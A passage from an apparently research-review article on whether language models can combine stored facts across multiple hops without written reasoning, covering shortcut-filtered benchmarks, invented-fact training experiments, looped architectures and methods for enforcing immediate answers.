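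Finally, a model may have memorized the answer to the whole question. Benchmarks are often public, so their questions and answers can end up in training text. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) reports that a language model, without seeing any documents, could say who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The paper treats the model's answer, "Mike Medavoy", as coming from memory, which is a fault in a test of reading. In a test of stored facts, the same answer is ambiguous. The model may have memorized it, or it may have recalled the distributor and then the founder, which is what such a test is meant to measure.

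Writing new questions removes this ambiguity. For *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) wrote 24 new prompts and left the answers out of the post so that future models would not train on them. Subramani had suspected that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did well without written reasoning because it had trained on the test problems, but largely dropped that suspicion after seeing how it handled the new prompts.

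Four of the prompts lead to the same chemical element through chains of different lengths. In the shortest, the model has to recall which inventor gave Belgrade's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Astra got this right every time. Its accuracy fell to 70% when a description based on the Danube replaced "Belgrade", to 62% when "the longest river flowing through Ulm" replaced "the Danube", and to 20% when "the birth city of Albert Einstein" replaced "Ulm". A model that guessed from the last part of the chain would have done about equally well on all four, so the decline suggests that Astra's answers depended on the earlier hops. Subramani still thinks it possible that Astra answered some of the 24 without taking every step.

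### Finding shortcuts in a model's behavior

Yang, Sun and colleagues tested for shortcuts by masking the head or one of the relations in a question and checking whether the model still gave the answer. They looked for three types of shortcut: an exact match, a link between the head and the answer, and a link between the wording of the relation and the answer. They counted a question as latent composition only if it passed these checks, had a single answer, and led the model to name the right bridge when it wrote out its steps.

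For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, 1,878 of 4,728 two-hop questions (40%) met the definition of a shortcut and 328 (7%) met the definition of latent composition. The other 2,522 met neither, so these figures don't show what share of the model's right answers came from shortcuts. The classification also depends on the quality of the questions. One sample question is about the president of the country where the Sydney Opera House is located, but Australia has no president.

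Masking tests the model itself, so it works even if nobody knows what was in the training text. But it can miss a shortcut that depends on how words combine in the full question. For example, a model may connect "Eiffel Tower" with "Paris" only when the word "capital" is also present. Searching the training text can catch such a case, because it only looks for documents that contain both names.

### How SOCRATES filters questions

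Yang and colleagues combined both methods to build SOCRATES, short for "shortcut-free latent reasoning". They first chose relations and facts that would make shortcuts less likely. Many of the chains link entities that have little to do with each other, such as a person and the writer who won the Nobel Prize in the year that person was born, so few texts are likely to mention both.

They then searched 4.8 billion documents for the head and answer of each question. If the two appeared in the same document, they dropped the question, even if the document didn't connect them. The Johansson question would fail this test, since many articles about her also mention the United States. They also removed questions in which one name contained part of another. The finished set has 7,232 questions.

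In the last step, the researchers accounted for guessing before they calculated composability. They gave models prompts with information removed, such as the head entity, and excluded questions that a model could still answer. For the Olympics question, the prompt might say only that the Games took place in the year a certain person was born.

The results are now dated, but they changed how researchers interpreted earlier scores. The best models at the time had a composability of about 80% when the bridge was a country and about 5% when it was a year. They did much better on the same questions when they wrote out their reasoning, so the questions could be answered. Composability was about three times as high when Yang and colleagues left in questions with shortcuts.

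They also checked Compositional Celebrities, the questions Press and colleagues used in 2022 to measure the compositionality gap. In 85% of the questions, the head and answer appeared together in at least one document. A right answer to one of these questions is therefore weak evidence of composition. The overlap is less of a problem for Press and colleagues' main finding, that models often failed to combine facts they had stored. Shortcuts let models answer correctly without combining facts, so removing them would probably have made the gap larger.

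The low score for years is a poor guide to current models. Most of the bridges in Greenblatt's two-hop questions are numbers, as in "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", and Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the set right. Greenblatt did not filter questions by searching training text, but took other precautions:

- Each type of question has many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would score below 5%.
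- The same is true of the intermediate values.
- The facts in a chain are largely unrelated, which makes it unlikely that a model has memorized the combination.
- Each hop has to require some recall, which rules out descriptions like "the 17th US president".

With these precautions, a score of 60% is unlikely to come from guessing. But the test differs too much from SOCRATES to show how much models have improved on year questions.

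### What the filter can and cannot establish

The first problem with the method is that two names can appear in the same document without the model learning any link between them. For example, a directory of thousands of people may list them pages apart. Even when a model has learned a link, it may still answer by combining the two facts.

The threefold difference in scores does not directly measure how much shortcuts contribute, because names that appear together also tend to be famous, and models may be better at combining facts about famous entities. Suppose a model gets 10% of the filtered questions right and 30% of the unfiltered ones. If it combines facts 10% of the time in both sets, shortcuts account for the other 20 points. If it combines facts 20% of the time in the unfiltered set because the entities are better known, shortcuts account for only 10. Separating the two effects would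 require question sets that match in fame and bridge type but differ in whether the names appear together.

Yang and colleagues reply that the filter is a precaution. They exclude questions whose head and answer might have appeared together in training, but they don't claim that a model used a shortcut on every one. The filter also discards some questions that a model would have answered by combining facts. Their analysis of models' internal states gives some independent support for the scores, because models formed a representation of the bridge more often on the kinds of question where composability was higher.

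The 4.8 billion documents are also only a stand-in for the text that a given model trained on. Most developers do not publish their training data, which may include private or licensed material. And a search can miss a pair of names if a document uses a nickname, a different spelling or another language.

Different text collections give different results. *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models* (2024) covers 3,000 questions of two to four hops and compares how often the relevant names appear together in Wikipedia and in Dolma, an open collection of training text. The correlation was 0.74, so the rate in one collection accounts for only a little over half of the variation in the other (0.74² ≈ 0.55). Yang and colleagues try to reduce this problem by searching a large amount of text, but nobody outside the companies that trained the models can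 check how many pairs the search missed.

Pairs that the filter missed matter more for high scores than for low ones. If it overlooked some shortcuts in the year questions, the true rate of composition was lower than 5%. If it overlooked some in the country questions, the 80% figure may be too high. University names could also have helped with the country questions, since a Portuguese name, for instance, narrows the likely countries to a few. A model that guessed the country instead of recalling it would still have to recall the anthem, but the same guess might let it pass the check for the first fact. Such guessing would help less with the year questions, because a person's name gives almost no clue to their exact year of birth.

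The third problem is that the remaining questions are an unusual mix. A single type accounts for 4,484 of the 7,232 questions, or 62%. The filter tends to keep questions that join unrelated facts and to remove questions about two related things, because texts about one often mention the other. People are more likely to ask where the director of a film was born than which writer won a prize in the year the director was born. A low average on SOCRATES therefore doesn't show that models rarely combine facts in ordinary use.

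Yang and colleagues address this by reporting composability separately for each type of bridge, but that can't restore the questions that the filter removed.

### CRiT-QA: invented answers and false trails

Another approach, used by two benchmarks from 2026, is to leave the shortcut in place but make it lead to a wrong answer. Both benchmarks give the model at least some of the facts, so neither is a pure test of stored facts.

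CRiT-QA is a test of reading. Yun and colleagues illustrate the problem it addresses with the question "In which county is Mark Dismore's birthplace located?" A model received a paragraph about Greenfield, the seat of Hancock County in Indiana, and correctly answered "Hancock County" by picking the only county in the paragraph. When they asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable.

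The starting point was MuSiQue, a benchmark by Trivedi and colleagues that joins single questions into chains of two to four hops. A language model kept each question but replaced every intermediate and final answer with an invented one, then rewrote the supporting paragraphs to match. For the question about *UHF*, the new text might say that the fictional Larkspur Pictures distributed the film and that the fictional Edda Crane founded the company, which would make the original answer, "Mike Medavoy", wrong.

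The language model also wrote a false chain for each hop. Each leaves the correct chain at a different point and ends at an entity of the same type as the right answer. One might lead from *UHF* to the company that restored the film, then to that company's owner. Another might start correctly with Larkspur Pictures but continue to the person who bought it. Because the text now mentions several people, a model can no longer succeed by picking the only person in it.

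The table shows how often two models gave exactly the right answer as Yun and colleagues changed the text.

| What the model received | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 59.1% | 35.0% |
| Paragraphs with invented answers | 50.9% | 24.8% |
| Invented answers and false trails | 47.7% | 19.3% |
| Question only | 0% | 0% |

The false trails had a fairly small effect, lowering Gemini's score by 3.1 points. The paper gives two scores for Gemini on the full benchmark, 44.3% in the main results and 47.7% elsewhere, and doesn't explain this larger difference of 3.4 points.

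All ten models tested scored lowest on four-hop questions. GPT-4o's score fell from 43.8% with two hops to 31.9% with four. But four-hop questions also have more distractors (four rather than two), so the decline could come from the longer chain, the additional distractors or both.

The larger drop, from the invented answers, is also hard to interpret. Yun and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of setting aside memorized facts, but the rewritten paragraphs may be less clear than the originals, and some of the questions may no longer have a correct answer. Yun and colleagues do not report a score for human readers, which would help show how much of the drop comes from these faults. They acknowledge that text written by a language model may contain stylistic clues, which could raise scores.

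A more tightly controlled experiment suggests that recalling the original answer is not the main cause of such drops. For *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They made ten fictional versions of each article by replacing the names, numbers and dates, while keeping the structure and any necessary relationships, such as the order of events. Fifteen people checked and corrected the original questions and the rules for replacing names and numbers.

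In CRiT-QA, all nine models did significantly worse on the fictional versions of reasoning questions whose answers had changed. One model's score fell by 15.7 points on one type of question. When models failed on a fictional version, they rarely gave the answer from the real article. Some models also did worse on questions that only required them to find a stated fact. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B dropped 7 points on these, the same as on the reasoning questions. Unfamiliar names evidently make a text harder to use even when a question doesn't require combining facts. The drop is therefore weak evidence that models had been reciting memorized answers to the original questions.

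### MHRBench-Dual: a second chain with the same relations

The false trails in CRiT-QA use different relations from the correct chain, so a model can still use the wording of the question to help find that chain. For example, if the question asks who founded a company, only one paragraph may mention a founder. *Knowledge Interaction in Hypernetwork-Based Continual Learning* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) removes this clue by adding a second chain with the same relations but different entities.

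Suppose a prompt says that Mara Lind's sister is Ilse Lind and that Ilse was born in Dree. A model asked where Mara's sister was born can answer "Dree" without combining the two facts, because Dree is the only birthplace in the prompt. A researcher can test for this by adding that Jon Hale's sister is Clara Venn and that Clara was born in Osk, then asking the same question about Mara and about Jon. A model that follows the chain will change its answer from Dree to Osk. Relying on the word "born" gives no basis for that change, because the word appears with both towns.

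Zheng, Hu and colleagues used this design to study SHINE, a system that adds a second network to Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The second network reads a document and turns it into an adapter, a small set of changes to the way the model processes text. The model can then use facts stored in its original training, facts in the prompt, and facts in the adapter. The stored facts came from MQuAKE, and the researchers kept only those that Qwen3-8B could recall. The other facts were new and involved made-up names.

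The basic benchmark, MHRBench, has one chain per question, and MHRBench-Dual adds a second. The table shows how often SHINE gave the right final answer to two-hop questions. The last two columns cover questions about the first and second chains.

| First fact | Second fact | One chain | Two chains: first | Two chains: second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | In the prompt | 80.1% | 82.1% | 80.5% |
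| In the prompt | Stored | 83.0% | 62.9% | 63.5% |
| In the adapter | In the prompt | 96.4% | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| In the prompt | In the adapter | 55.3% | 14.5% | 14.9% |
| Stored | In the adapter | 3.1% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| In the adapter | Stored | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.9% |

SHINE's score of 96.4% with one chain, the highest, fell almost to zero with two. The low score alone does not show that SHINE had been matching relations, because a model that picked at random between the two final answers would still be right about half the time. 88% of SHINE's outputs matched no entity in either chain, so the second chain seems to have disrupted the system as well as removing a shortcut. The comparison between right and wrong answers is stronger evidence. On questions about the first chain, SHINE gave that chain's answer 1.5% of the time and the other chain's answer 1.4% of the time. Its answers did not depend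 on which person the question named, so the original 96.4% is no evidence of composition.

SHINE did much better when it had to combine a stored fact with one in the prompt. When the first fact was stored and the second was in the prompt, it gave the right answer about 81% of the time and the wrong chain's answer about 5% of the time. In the reverse order, the second chain lowered its score by about 20 points, but it gave the wrong chain's answer less than 1% of the time. The extra facts made the task harder, but the model was evidently not choosing an answer from the relation alone. This is good evidence that it could link a recalled fact to one it had just read, but it does not show whether it could link two recalled facts.

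On three-hop questions that used all three sources, SHINE scored between 22 and 68% with one chain, depending on which source supplied which fact. With two chains, it chose each chain's final answer at a similar rate regardless of which chain the question was about. These results come from one system built on one fairly small model, and the failures mostly involve its adapter, so they are weak evidence about models in general.

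Other models can answer correctly despite many more decoys. Detkov and colleagues gave three recent open models a chain of facts with invented names, mixed with 16 other chains that used the same relations. A guess among the 17 final answers would be right about 6% of the time. Without written reasoning, all three models answered at least 94% of questions correctly for chains of up to three hops. At six hops, one scored 29% and the other two did no better than chance. The facts in this test were short statements, whereas CRiT-QA spreads its facts across paragraphs of ordinary text. Much of the difficulty of CRiT-QA may therefore come from finding the facts rather than linking them.

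Relation cues alone are less useful when every fact is stored, because a model that has learned thousands of birthplaces cannot find the right one from the word "born", except by guessing a common answer. But it may still have learned a direct link from the head entity to the answer, and a decoy in the prompt does not show whether it has. To control whether the model learns such a link, researchers have to choose its training text, which they can do by teaching it invented facts.

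## Tests on invented facts

Invented facts let researchers keep most shortcuts out of a test instead of estimating how common they are.

### How the test works

Suppose a researcher teaches a model the facts about Mara and Ilse Lind. One set of documents states in many wordings that Mara's sister is Ilse, and another states that Ilse was born in Dree. No document mentions both Mara and Dree. The researcher asks about each fact separately to confirm that the model has stored it, then asks where Mara's sister was born and requires an immediate answer. The training text usually includes solved two-hop questions about other people so that the model has practiced the task.

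If the model answers such questions correctly far more often than chance, this is strong evidence that it combines facts, because it can't have memorized the answers and no document linked Mara directly to Dree.

A failure is harder to interpret. If the model answers the one-hop questions correctly, it knows the facts, and if it answers the two-hop question correctly when it writes out its reasoning, it understands the question. The failure then shows only that the model does not combine two facts learned in this particular way without writing out its reasoning. It might still combine facts that appeared in thousands of varied documents during ordinary training.

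### Couples and birthplaces

Balesni and colleagues ran this test on Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 693 sets of three linked names: a person, their spouse, and the spouse's city of birth. For 450 sets, the fine-tuning text contained both facts and the two-hop question, answered once with written steps and once without. For the other 243, it contained only the two facts. Each question and answer appeared in 30 wordings, which made 68,580 training examples.

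The models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and did well on the 243 unseen two-hop questions when they wrote out the steps. Without the steps, all four scored no better than chance. The two open models gave the correct city about the same probability as a city that was the answer to some other question.

One possible cause is the order in which a model stores its facts. Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, each passing its result up to the next. If the layers that hold Ilse's birthplace come before the layers that identify Ilse as Mara's sister, the model finds the bridge too late to use it. But facts stored at random would be in the right order about half the time, so this alone would leave accuracy near 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced the right order by training lower layers on the first facts and higher layers on the second,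 but the model still failed. Training it to represent the bridge internally didn't help either, because it learned to do this for the practice questions but not for new ones.

Fine-tuning worked better when both facts about a couple were in the same document. Llama's accuracy without written steps then rose above chance, but it fell when the researchers inserted facts about three other couples between the two facts, and it returned to chance with ten other couples. These successes are weak evidence of composition because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model can directly link a person to the spouse's birthplace when both appear in the same document.

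### One invented fact and one real one

In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. They made 17 small datasets that each linked about 20 fictional people to real things, and fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on each. In one dataset, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. The two-hop questions also required a fact the model had learned before fine-tuning, such as who created Scala or when it first appeared.

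The model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the real ones. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out steps. If it could recall the real fact for every question it got right, it combined the facts in about 31% of the cases where it could recall the real one (0.20 / 0.65).

No document connected Nadia with Scala's creator, so the model could not have learned that link directly. The model also gave the right answers clearly more probability than the same answers shuffled among the questions, so a habit of giving common answers doesn't explain the result. An 8-billion-parameter model can therefore combine two facts it learned separately, although it usually doesn't. The scores varied widely with the type of question.

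Balesni and colleagues could not explain why models can combine an invented fact with a real one but not two invented facts. They ruled out differences in the learning rate, the number of training passes and the use of paraphrases as explanations. When they mixed real and invented facts, they tested only chains that start with the invented fact, which leaves open whether a model could start from a real fact and finish with an invented one.

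### A hundred thousand invented people

Fine-tuning might store facts in an unusual way, so another approach is to train a model on invented facts from the start. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI design from 2019, this way on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person has six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. This allows questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

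The researchers divided the people into an exposed group and a held-out group, placing each person in the same group as their friend and enemy. They trained the model on biographies of everyone and, for the exposed group only, on text that combined two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. They then fine-tuned it on questions about three quarters of the exposed group and tested it on the remaining quarter and the held-out group.

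Without any composed text, the model correctly answered 97% of one-hop questions and 1% of two-hop questions about the held-out group. The table shows five of the nine kinds of text the researchers tried adding for the exposed group.

| Text added for the exposed group | Two-hop, exposed | Two-hop, held out | One-hop, held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single facts written as triples | 1% | 1% | 97% |
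| Two-hop sentences that name the bridge | 2% | 2% | 89% |
| Two-hop sentences that omit the bridge | 54% | 1% | 75% |
| Two-hop triples that omit the bridge | 71% | 1% | 40% |
| Two-hop sentences and triples, with and without the bridge | 76% | 1% | 82% |

The added text made the model forget some single facts about the held-out group, but this can't explain the failures. In the last row, the model still recalled 82% of those facts. If it had combined them reliably, it would have answered about 67% of the two-hop questions (0.82²) instead of 1%.

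The 76% for the exposed group is weaker evidence of composition than it looks. The fine-tuning did not include the people in the test, but the earlier text had covered them in two-hop form, so the model may have stored some of the combined answers whole. It also answered only 1% of three-hop questions about the same people. Karmim and colleagues suggest that the added text created associations for particular people rather than a reusable skill.

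### Why the second hop matters

Because Karmim and colleagues held out whole people, their results do not show which of the two facts has to appear in composed text. Zhang and colleagues separated the two. They trained a model on all 40,000 single facts about an artificial world of 2,000 entities, and on 273,600 two-hop examples built from 95% of those facts. The model saw the other 5% only as single facts. The table shows how it did on new combinations.

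| First fact used in two-hop examples? | Second fact used in two-hop examples? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect |
| No | Yes | Clear improvement late in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

In the invented world, this would mean that a model must be trained on text that uses Ilse's birthplace as a second hop, such as the sentence "The leader of Corvane's delegation at the Treaty of Osk was born in Dree." It could then answer where Mara's sister was born, even if no two-hop example had mentioned Mara. Without any such text, it would fail, even though it had stored the fact that Ilse was born in Dree.

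*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) reports an even narrower test. The training data included certain facts alone and as first hops, but never as second hops. The model failed only on questions that needed those facts as second hops, and its other scores did not change.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to how their eight-layer model divides the lookups between layers. When it answers a two-hop question, the lower layers identify the bridge, and the upper layers have to look up the second fact. When a question needs only one fact, the lower layers can find the answer on their own. The upper layers only pass it on, so they never learn to look that fact up.

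To test this explanation, the researchers gave the upper layers extra training on the held-out facts, presented as internal states instead of words. Scores rose substantially on the questions the model had been failing, although it had seen no new two-hop examples. This result supports the explanation more strongly than a correlation alone would.

If the explanation is right, a model that answers two-hop questions immediately must store a fact in two places. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, found signs of this by measuring how much models of different sizes can learn. Immediate answers used capacity as if the model had learned each fact twice, while answers with written reasoning needed each fact only once. However, the researchers found no evidence of a second copy when they looked for it inside the models.

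Balesni and colleagues propose a related cause. A model learns to produce Ilse's name as the answer to one question and to read it as a word in another. The internal form the name takes as an answer may not work as the starting point for a second lookup. Writing the name down avoids this problem because the model can then read it as a word.

### Running the same layers twice

A model could avoid storing facts twice by using the same layers for both hops. Zhang and colleagues built a looped model in which the top four layers share their parameters with the bottom four, so whatever the model learns about a single fact on the first pass is available on the second. The table shows its accuracy on the two kinds of question that the standard model failed. GPT and Llama refer to model designs, since the researchers trained the models themselves. The real facts come from Wikidata.

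| Looped model | Second fact never in a two-hop example | Neither fact in a two-hop example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, artificial world | 97% | 84% |
| Llama, artificial world | 83% | 54% |
| GPT, real facts | 79% | 66% |
| Llama, real facts | 74% | 62% |

*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also reports that sharing layers lets a model combine facts that never appeared together in training. The paper used a world of the same size.

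Zhang and Chen (2026), a separate team, found in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* that looping isn't always enough. They used two artificial worlds with no entities in common. The model learned all the single facts of both worlds but saw two-hop examples from only one. It saw two such examples per single fact, compared with about seven in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A plain looped model answered at most 1.2% of two-hop questions about the other world.

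Zhang and Chen then designed three looped models that pass the bridge to the second pass in the same form as an ordinary input word. Two of these answered nearly all the questions about the other world, but only when training scored only the final answer. When they were trained to predict every word, as ordinary language models are, one of the two failed completely. The other reached 78% on average and then declined, ending between 14% and 86% depending on the run. It still recalled the single facts, so the failure was in the second hop.

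Many other controlled studies also train models only on the answer, so the decline affects how to interpret their results. A looped design that works with that training might not work in a language model that learns from ordinary text.

### Changing the training text instead

Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept a standard model and changed how they presented single facts to it. Their two-hop examples list a head, then a first relation, then a second relation. A single fact has only one relation, which normally comes earlier in the sequence. They repeated each single fact with a meaningless placeholder that moved its relation into the later position, and added no two-hop examples.

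The model then learned to combine facts that had never appeared in a two-hop example, and eventually did so perfectly. Three variations show what this depended on:

- When only the held-out facts appeared in the new format, the model failed to combine them.
- When all the other facts but only some of the held-out ones appeared in it, the model succeeded in part.
- When the researchers removed the two-hop examples, the model failed on every kind of two-hop question.

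The model therefore needed both practice at combining facts and a format that connected the practiced facts with the held-out ones. The main experiment used a world of only 200 entities, and its placeholder has no obvious counterpart in ordinary text.

An even simpler change is to add examples that map each bridge entity to itself, such as "Ilse Lind is Ilse Lind". *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that this lets a model answer unseen two-hop questions. But the paper attributes this to a shortcut from the head to the answer, not to two lookups in turn, and accuracy falls as the task becomes more complex. The method did not work when Venuto and Venuto tried it without two-hop examples in their more complex world.

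Keeping the head and the answer in separate documents prevents a model from reading a link between them, but this result suggests that training may still create one. Accuracy alone can't show whether the model used such a link or did a real second lookup.

### How many examples a model needs

Yao and colleagues found that models needed far more practice questions for longer chains. The table shows accuracy on new questions about their larger population of 500 invented people.

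| Training questions | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 99.9% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| 100,000 | – | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| 200,000 | – | 94.6% | 3.7% |
| 1,000,000 | – | – | 6.3% |
| 2,000,000 | – | – | 100% |

The improvement comes suddenly, so a researcher who had stopped at a million four-hop questions might have concluded that the model could not learn the task.

The high two-hop score fits Zhang and colleagues' findings. The 20,000 training questions were half of all possible questions, and they used about 2,000 facts as the second hop, each about ten times on average. The test questions were new combinations of facts that the training questions had already used in the same positions.

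The order of training also made a large difference. When the model learned two-hop questions first and longer ones later, it needed only 40,000 three-hop questions and 100,000 four-hop questions. Mixing questions of all lengths from the start helped much less. Text on the web has no such order, so this method is more useful for designing training than for judging what existing models have learned.

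Yao and colleagues found that more hops also require more layers. In their four-hop model, each hop mostly took place higher in the stack than the one before. They proved that in the worst case the number of layers L must satisfy

L ≥ k / (8pdH),

where k is the number of hops, p the number of bits used for each value, d the width of the model, and H the number of attention heads, the parts that move information between words. The proof assumes that attention does not depend on the person named in the question. The bound rises in proportion to k but is extremely loose. With 16-bit values and the width of 768 and 12 heads of the smallest GPT-2, it demands one layer for roughly every 1.2 million hops. The experiments are therefore the better evidence that a few extra hops need extra depth.

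The ratio of composed facts to single facts also matters. In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) put the minimum for small GPT-2-style models at about 3.6, with faster learning at higher ratios, up to 18. The ratio is only about 0.5 in the Wikipedia-based questions of Ho and colleagues. Abramov and colleagues raised it by having a language model generate more facts, and found that even false ones could help. A small GPT-2 model then scored almost 100% on comparison questions, but these have no bridge entity, so the score is little evidence of whether the model can chain facts.

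The ratio in Balesni and colleagues' main experiment was also 0.5, with one two-hop fact for every two single facts about a couple. They acknowledge that this may have been too low for the models to learn to combine facts. Zhang and colleagues used a ratio of 7.2, but their standard model still failed when the second fact had not been used in that position during training. Enough examples may teach a model to combine facts without enabling it to combine every fact it has stored.

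### Small models and fine-tuned facts

Most of the models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and the larger ones learned the invented facts through fine-tuning. Either the small size or the fine-tuning could produce failures that ordinary pretraining would not.

Neither explanation accounts for all the failures by itself. Karmim et al. and Zhang et al. trained their models from scratch, so fine-tuning did not cause those failures. Tiny model size does not explain why GPT-4o also failed when both facts were invented. But none of these experiments involved training a large model from scratch on invented facts, which would remove both problems at once.

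Karmim and colleagues tested GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters, and all three answered 1% of two-hop questions about held-out people correctly. They argue that model size cannot make up for missing examples. The range of sizes is too narrow to settle this, especially since *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Gemini 3 Pro can combine many real facts without written reasoning.

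The evidence against fine-tuning is also mixed. Models can use fine-tuned facts in written steps, as they did in ParallelEvents, so the facts are not just memorized sentences. In the Scala example, the model could also use a fine-tuned fact as a first hop. Models may fail with the invented spouses because they need to know an entity well before they can use it as a bridge. Scala appears in many documents, whereas each invented spouse appeared in only two individual facts.

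Zhang and colleagues' experiment counts against familiarity as the whole explanation. Each entity in their world is the subject of 20 facts, and on average 19 of them could appear in two-hop examples. The model therefore had plenty of practice using most entities as bridges, but it still failed when a question required one of the few facts that had never been a second hop.

Allen-Zhu's birth-year test provides evidence about larger models trained on ordinary text, although it supplies the facts in the prompt and so doesn't test recall. The 64 models had been trained on one to two trillion tokens, mostly from the web. In short prompts, they found a directly stated birth year at least 99% of the time, so the extra hop evidently caused most of them to fail the two-hop version. Other wordings did not help. Allen-Zhu recommends including simple two-hop examples early in pretraining.

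Llama 3 8B is the same size as the largest of these models but had much more training. It performed above chance when Balesni and colleagues put one relevant couple and ten others in its prompt, so the failure is not inherent to models of that size.

### Does exposure explain the results?

The exposure hypothesis is that a model can use a stored fact as a second hop only if its training text already used the fact that way. The table compares this hypothesis with the main results for immediate answers.

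| Experiment | Had the second fact been a second hop in training? | Two-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni and colleagues, two invented facts in separate documents | No | Chance |
| Balesni and colleagues, invented fact followed by a real one | Probably | About 20% |
| Karmim and colleagues, exposed people | Yes, with most formats | Up to 76% |
| Karmim and colleagues, held-out people | No | 1–2% |
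| Zhang and colleagues, standard model | No | Near chance |
| Zhang and colleagues, looped model | No | 54–97% |
| Venuto and Venuto, placeholder format | No, but its relation had been in the same position | Eventually perfect |

The hypothesis accounts for the first five rows. It could explain why one invented fact can work when two do not, since ordinary text probably contains sentences that refer to Scala by a description and then mention its creator, but no text had done the same for the invented spouses. Nobody has checked this for the facts in the experiment. The hypothesis would also fit the large gap between country and year questions in SOCRATES if writers describe countries without naming them more often than they do years.

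The last two rows show that composed text is not necessary. They better fit a weaker version of the hypothesis, that the layers performing the second lookup must have access to the fact. Composed text, shared layers or a matching format can provide this access. Ordinary pretraining may have some similar effect. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* suggests that pretraining already gives large models something like the examples that map an entity to itself.

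Some of the evidence for exposure is also ambiguous. In Karmim and colleagues' experiment, the composed text may have supplied the answers as well as practice in using the facts. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing new combinations, so their result is stronger evidence, but they used a small model and an artificial world.

A direct test would teach a large model new facts about familiar entities, such as an invented prize named after Scala. Half of these facts would also appear in the training text as the second hop in two-hop examples about people who are not in the test. Both halves would appear equally often overall, so that the model stored them equally well. If exposure to a fact as a second hop is what matters, the model should answer new two-hop questions correctly much more often for the first half. If it did equally well on both, the failures in small models would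 be a poor guide to large ones. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether long documents that mention related facts together, as ordinary text often does, could replace explicit two-hop examples.

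## Immediate answers and written reasoning compared

The models Balesni and colleagues tested could not combine two invented facts when they had to answer at once, but they did well on the same questions when they could write out their steps. Models show a similar gap with real facts. The gap has narrowed since 2024, partly because models have improved and partly because researchers found ways to get better immediate answers from them.

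### What writing the bridge changes

To answer "In which town was Mara Lind's sister born?" immediately, a model has to identify Ilse Lind and find her birthplace in a single pass through its layers. If it writes Ilse's name first, it can use all its layers to find the birthplace.

Written reasoning tests whether a model can split the question correctly and recall each fact. If it splits the question correctly with probability d and recalls the two facts with probabilities p1 and p2, its expected score is about d × p1 × p2. To answer immediately, the model must also use the result of the first lookup in the second without writing it down. When the facts and wording are the same, this extra requirement probably explains most of the difference in scores. Some of the difference may come from other benefits of writing, such as the chance to notice a mistake.

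Amos, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States*, fine-tuned small Qwen2.5 models on two-hop questions. On one version of the test, the models scored 54.8% after training to write out their steps and 33.5% after training to give only the answer. The researchers also added a component that writes short notes while the model is still reading the question and feeds them into an early layer as internal states. This version scored 54.9% without writing any steps in its reply. The notes are still in words, so this isn't strictly latent composition. But the score suggests that writing out steps helps by returning the intermediate result to the early layers, and that this result need not appear in the reply.

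### Enforcing an immediate answer

Models trained to follow instructions tend to explain their answers, so Yang and colleagues presented each SOCRATES question as a blank to fill in, with an instruction meant to suppress written steps. They excluded a right answer if the model had written the bridge first, as in "1984, United States", or had listed several candidates. In a January 2026 study using two-hop to four-hop questions, Greenblatt instead marked an answer wrong if anything came before it, apart from a few stock openings such as "answer:".

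A model's score can depend on how the researcher counts correct answers that the model gives after writing the bridge. Suppose a model knows both facts behind each of 100 questions. It answers 30 correctly at once, gets 50 wrong, and writes the bridge before giving the right answer to the other 20. Its score is 30 out of 80, or 37.5%, if the researcher excludes those 20, and 30% if the researcher marks them wrong.

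A researcher can also put solved examples in the prompt that give only the answer, so that the model does the same. Yang and colleagues avoided this because the choice of examples can bias the results. Another method is to write the start of the model's reply. Many recent models reason in a separate block before they reply. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) supplied an empty reasoning block to make one such model, Kimi K2.5, skip this stage.

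Commercial services give researchers less control. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has no setting to turn off its reasoning. Greenblatt worked around this by supplying the start of each reply through another company's service, adding 20 solved examples and limiting replies to 20 tokens. Any reply that still included reasoning counted as wrong.

The resulting scores could be too low, because the unusual setup may confuse the model, or too high, if the model sometimes reasoned and the service didn't return the reasoning. Greenblatt puts the chance of a significant overestimate at slightly under 10%. Gemini's near-chance score on four-hop questions is evidence against hidden reasoning, since Claude Opus 4.5 answered more than 95% of those questions correctly when it was allowed to reason. Raising the 20-token limit also made little difference.

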